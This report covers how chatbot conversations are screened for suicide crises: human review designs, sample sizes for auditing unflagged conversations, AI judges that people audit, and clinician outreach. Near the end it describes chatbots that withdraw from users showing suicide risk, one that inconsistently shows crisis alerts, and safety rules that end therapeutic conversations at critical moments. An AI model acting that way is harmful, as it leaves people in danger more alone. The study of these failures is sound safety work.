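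Such a requirement would also make dismissing a conversation more work than reporting it. Reviewers might then report more doubtful cases to avoid the form, which would reduce misses without making them better at recognizing crises. In the worked example, a 30-second form would add 71 hours of work for 8,548 dismissals.

### Excerpts, whole conversations and summaries

Reviewers who see only the flagged message can work quickly but may misunderstand it. Byun and colleagues' tests of models suggest that reading more text isn't always enough, since a reader also has to connect statements made far apart. A reasonable design would open at the flagged message and let the reviewer scroll through the rest of the conversation. Cerebral's alerts contained the full text of the message and a link to the patient's medical chart, so specialists could check the context.

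A summary can cover weeks of conversation, but reviewers can't tell from the summary alone what it omits. OpenAI's safety summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Linking each sentence of a summary to the messages behind it would let reviewers check doubtful claims.

Another precaution is to use summaries of earlier conversations only as context. The chatbot Sona, made by a US digital health company, uses a classifier that reads each finished conversation together with up to five such summaries. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports that the classifier may use the summaries to interpret the current conversation but can't raise an alert because of them alone. This rule prevents one mistaken summary from causing repeated alerts, but the classifier could miss someone who was in danger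 last week and now writes only about ordinary things.

### Auditing conversations the filter did not flag

Whatever the screen design, someone must read conversations the filter did not flag to estimate how many crises it missed. If a fraction p of these contain a crisis, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor needs to read about 3/p conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one crisis, and about 6.3/p for the same chance of finding at least three. The table assumes three minutes per conversation and an auditor who misses no crises.

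| Crises among unflagged conversations | To find at least one | To find at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 (15 hours) | 630 (about 32 hours) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 (150 hours) | 6,300 (315 hours) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 (1,500 hours) | 63,000 (3,150 hours) |

The worked example, with 100 crises among 989,110 unflagged conversations, is close to the last row. Even if an auditor read 99,000 of them and found ten crises, the filter's true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 95%. A real auditor would also overlook some crises, especially when they are this rare, which would make the filter look better than it is.

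A company can avoid most of this work by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold. Under the assumptions of the earlier threshold table, the 25,650 highest-scoring unflagged conversations contain about 64 of the 100 missed crises. An auditor could expect to find ten missed crises by reading about 4,000 of these conversations, which takes 200 hours instead of nearly 5,000.

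Stamatis and colleagues used a similar check in their study of Ash. They applied their review process to 318 conversations that the AI judge had flagged in only one or two of four attempts. None involved a user in crisis who received no crisis resources. With a sample of that size, the true rate of such cases could still be as high as 0.94%.

Auditing only near misses can overlook real crises that the filter scores very low, which might happen if a user used coded language. In the worked example, the other 36 missed crises are spread among more than 960,000 conversations. The company therefore also needs a smaller random sample of those conversations, and must give each crisis found there more weight when it estimates the total. User complaints and later reports of harm can point to more missed crises, though they don't form a random sample.

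### AI reviewers that people audit

An AI judge can read far more of the unflagged conversations than people can. In the Ash study's random sample, the AI judge wrongly flagged 5 of 594 harmless conversations. At that rate, it would flag about 8,300 of the harmless conversations that the filter passed over in the worked example. If it also caught all 100 missed crises, people could find them by reading the flagged conversations for about 420 hours, or just over four hours per crisis, compared with nearly 500 hours per crisis in a random audit. The judge would probably catch fewer than 100, because some crises that one model misses will also be missed by another.

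AI reviewers have done well in small tests. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026), a version of GPT-5 read 100 whole conversations between users and an AI therapist. Clinicians had invented the conversations and made about half of the risks subtle. The model found all 21 conversations in which users showed signs of self-harm and raised no false alarms about it. With only 21 cases, its true hit rate could be as low as 84%, and real users may be harder to understand than invented ones. The model recognized only 74% of the cases in which the AI therapist responded badly to self-harm.

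Sona's classifier, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, also performed well on dialogues from the collection by Byun and colleagues. It caught all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 2 of 309 others. The comparison left out dialogues with only early warning signs, the ones most likely to cause disagreement. Even at these rates, only about 13% of its alerts would be real if 0.1% of dialogues involved active suicidal thoughts.

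*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for harmful or unhelpful replies. GPT-5's ratings of how severe these failures were matched human experts' ratings more closely than the older o3's did, and o3's matched more closely than o1's. The judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, which are about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules. A crisis audit could use the same signal to choose which unflagged conversations to read, although it would favor people who show their distress.

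AI reviewers don't get tired during a shift, and they reduce the amount of distressing material people have to read. They may also expose users' secrets to fewer people. *aipsy-judge* presents a small model that runs entirely on a company's own computers and still caught 92% of crises in the paper's test. The main objection is that an AI reviewer repeats the same mistake across similar conversations. If it doesn't understand a code that users write in, it may miss every message in that code, whereas a tired person might still catch some of them.

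People could audit an AI reviewer by rereading a sample of the flagged conversations it dismissed. This is fairly quick because crises are common in the queue. But auditors who usually find nothing wrong will have the same reasons to become complacent as anyone else who checks a reliable machine. Planted test cases would help show whether they were still paying attention.

### Human contact and immediate help

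A clinician who reviews the text can also call the user, ask direct questions and arrange for someone to visit. Glasner and colleagues studied how well this worked for Sona's users, first with 624 adults and then with 650 with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. Alerts came from a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts and, in the second group, also from the classifier that read conversations.

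On average, clinicians first tried to contact people about 11 minutes after an alert. They reached only 31% of those with alerts in the first group and 42% in the second, where they also used text messages. In one of the 71 assessments completed in the second group, the person was having thoughts of suicide at that moment. Clinicians had failed to reach this person by phone, email and text after an earlier alert. After another alert at the 30-day follow-up, the person answered a text and described concrete plans. The clinician asked the local crisis service to arrange a welfare check.

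Several participants said in interviews that they appreciated the contact, though it had surprised them. One said it made them respect the app more. Only seven people gave interviews, and clinicians had reached all of them, so their views may not represent those of people who ignored the calls. Some users might also write less openly if they knew a stranger could phone them.

Help given inside the conversation reaches the person while they are still there. When a questionnaire answer triggers an alert, Sona shows crisis numbers without waiting for a clinician. A chatbot can also ask whether the user is safe, refuse to give dangerous information and encourage the user to contact someone they trust. None of this requires a human reader, so it can be offered at any hour to every user whose danger the chatbot recognizes.

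Chatbots have become better at recognizing danger that develops gradually. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that changes to ChatGPT had improved its rate of safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave 70% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe.

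Other tests have found serious failures. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* reports that ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, inconsistently showed crisis alerts to simulated users who described specific plans to harm themselves. The open model in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) tended to withdraw from users as they showed signs of suicide risk. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* describes safety rules that ended therapeutic conversations at critical moments. Withdrawing or ending the conversation when a user is in danger may leave them more alone.

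A chatbot also can't visit anyone, and it can't tell whether a user who promises to call a friend has done so. But it may get another chance to help people whom clinicians don't reach. Of the 99 people in Sona's second group whom clinicians never reached, 55 talked to the chatbot again.
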